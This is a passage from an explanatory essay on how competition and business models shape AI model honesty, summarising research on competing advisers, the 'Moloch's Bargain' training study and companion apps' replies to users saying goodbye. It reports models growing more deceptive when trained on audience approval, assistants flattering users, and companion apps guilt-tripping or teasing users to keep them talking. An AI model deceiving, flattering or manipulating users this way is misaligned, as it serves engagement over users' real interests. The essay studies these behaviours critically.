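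The theorem requires that some weighted average of the developers' interests roughly match the user's. No single developer has to share her interests. If the closest average differs from them by at most ε, then in every equilibrium:

user's benefit ≥ benefit from a perfectly loyal assistant − 2ε

One of their examples is a doctor who consults assistants built by two drug companies, Alder and Birch. Both companies want patients to do well, but each also wants to sell its own drug, and every extra sale for one is a lost sale for the other. The doctor uses Alder's assistant, which recommends Alder's drug too often, but Birch's assistant is currently no better for her patients.

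| Advice the doctor receives | Patients' benefit | Value to Alder | Value to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards Alder's drug | 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Honest | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Alder benefits from the biased advice, but Birch can offer an honest assistant. The doctor will choose it because it is better for her patients, and Birch then gets 10 instead of 1. A bias the other way would give Alder the same reason to offer honest advice. Because the biases cancel out, the two companies' average value always equals the patients' benefit. If patients are doing worse than they could, at least one company must gain by helping them, so bad advice can't be an equilibrium.

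Suppose Omar can choose between two assistants, and both developers gain when he leaves pleased with himself. Honest advice is worth 10 to him and flattery is worth 6, but a pleased user is worth an extra 5 to either developer.

| Advice Omar receives | Omar's benefit | Value to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Honest | 10 | 10 |

Neither developer gains by offering honest advice. Averaging their advice leaves their shared bias unchanged, and adding more developers that flatter users wouldn't remove it.

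The model omits the money a developer makes by taking a customer from a rival. An honest developer might earn enough from Omar's subscription to make up for losing the extra 5. But that depends on the theorem's other main assumption, that the user picks the assistant that serves him best. Omar may instead pick the one he enjoys, as a small majority did when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three assistants.

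Collina and colleagues also tested whether biases cancel out in practice. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then judge them again under up to 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted combination of the new judgements matched the original ones much better than those from any single version did. Combining different models' answers to opinion polls also came closer to people's answers than any one model did. So scattered errors can cancel out, but a tendency that all the models share would remain in every combination.

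*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models many users with different interests. If developers can make their assistants behave differently for each user, a similar condition on the developers' interests ensures that every user does well in every equilibrium. If each developer must offer everyone the same assistant, the result can be much worse. A developer might withhold information from everyone because it would lead some users to do things the developer dislikes. In one of the paper's examples, the assistants reveal essentially nothing useful.

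This is an argument for letting assistants adapt to their users, but it again assumes that users choose by their real interests, as does letting them pick a personality. An assistant that remembers Omar can learn both what helps him and what he likes to hear. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

### Training on an audience's choices

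A company can also use a language model to write its advertisements and train the model on the ones that sell. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for product sales, election campaigns and social media, using two small, publicly released models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and another language model played 20 people with different personalities who picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages.

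The summary of "Moloch's Bargain: Emergent Misalignment When LLMs Compete for Audiences" pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. But the sales figures come from two different training methods, and the election figures from two different models. For social media, the same model and training method produced a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement, 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

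The table matches the results for one training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. An untrained model would win half its contests against a copy of itself.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
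| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most messages stayed honest, and the 188.6 per cent increase in deceptive posts was a rise from about 2 in 100 to 5 in 100. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, so success with an audience doesn't always make a model less honest. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. Still, deception rose in five of the six comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

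For sales, the simulated buyers were a reasonable guide to real ones. People shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated figure. But they were only judging descriptions, not buying the products. Real customers could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone and leave a bad review, so a model trained on sales after returns might learn to be more careful.

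The experiment is better evidence about training on approval than about competition between firms. The researchers didn't vary the number of rivals, and a monopolist that trained its model on customers' choices could end up with a similarly deceptive model.

### When users try to say goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an AI friend or partner, so their developers have a particularly direct interest in keeping people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user 200 times per app, each time exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying it was leaving.

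| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas not to abandon the companion, and hints that something interesting was coming. Some of the apps let users create the characters, so the app developers may not have written or wanted every reply, but a company can exploit people without intending to.

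The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. People stayed because they were curious, and their ratings of expected enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

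The users lost only a minute and a half, and one conversation in an experiment can't show what happens over months. But the experiment is better evidence of exploitation than a long session would be, because the users had said what they wanted before the reply changed what they did.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion begged the user not to leave, and 43 after it hinted at one more thing. The difference between the hint and the neutral reply was not significant. A developer that cared about its reputation would drop the begging and keep the hint, which was also the most effective way to stop people from leaving.

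Deleting an account can be as emotional as ending a conversation. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Character.AI message warning people who delete their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". Websites similarly shame people who refuse an offer, but a Character.AI user may already be attached to the character.

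### Who pays for the assistant

How a developer earns money affects whether it gains from long conversations. Suppose an hour of use costs a developer 10 cents in computing. If a subscriber pays 20 dollars a month and talks for 20 hours, the developer makes 18 dollars. If she doubles her use, it makes only 16, so it would rather she renewed than talked longer. If the service is instead free and advertisements bring in 30 cents an hour, doubling her use raises the developer's profit from 4 dollars to 8.

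This fits Ichihashi and Kim's result that platforms choose less addictive designs when they can charge for the service. Subscriptions remove the reason to prolong conversations, but developers still gain from flattering users if people renew because an assistant makes them feel understood. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the company looks at whether users return, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but people also return to things they find addictive, such as slot machines.

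A business customer has more reason than a consumer to want the truth. An employer that pays for an assistant to check invoices loses money each time the assistant agrees with a mistake. Choosing the assistant is also a separate job from using it, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Flattery could return if the employer picks the assistant its staff like best. Developers may also sell the same model to businesses and consumers, as OpenAI's reluctance to give up GG's coding gains suggests. A business that buys the model for coding may then get the flattery too.

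Among the companion apps, manipulation was not clearly linked to how an app earned money. Of the five apps that De Freitas and colleagues found using these tactics, PolyBuzz and Talkie were the most manipulative and Chai was the least, and all three carried advertisements at the time. Replika and Character.ai relied on other income and fell in between. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from other differences between them.

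In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used and annotated five popular companion apps before and after paying for them. All five contained dark patterns that encouraged spending or longer use. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, which rewards the developer for each return. Linky included slot machine games. Both apps also sold subscriptions or other extras, so a developer can combine the incentives instead of choosing one.

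### Whether more rivals would help

The companion app market has nearly free entry. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Popular apps used dark patterns despite this roughly twentyfold increase. We can't tell whether the new competitors made the problem worse, because none of these studies compared the same apps before and after rivals arrived.

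The theorem about competing advisers suggests that which developers enter the market matters more than how many. If one developer that gains only when Omar does well joined the two flatterers, the condition would hold again, because its interests alone would match his. It would give him honest advice, and he would choose it over the flatterers.

Flourish may be the nearest real example. This wellness app is run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose, and it sold no premium extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it. Its companion never pressured people to stay when they said goodbye. Like Vanguard, Flourish gives customers an alternative from a seller with less reason to exploit them. But the other five apps in the study were still operating, and people who enjoy being urged to stay have little reason to switch.
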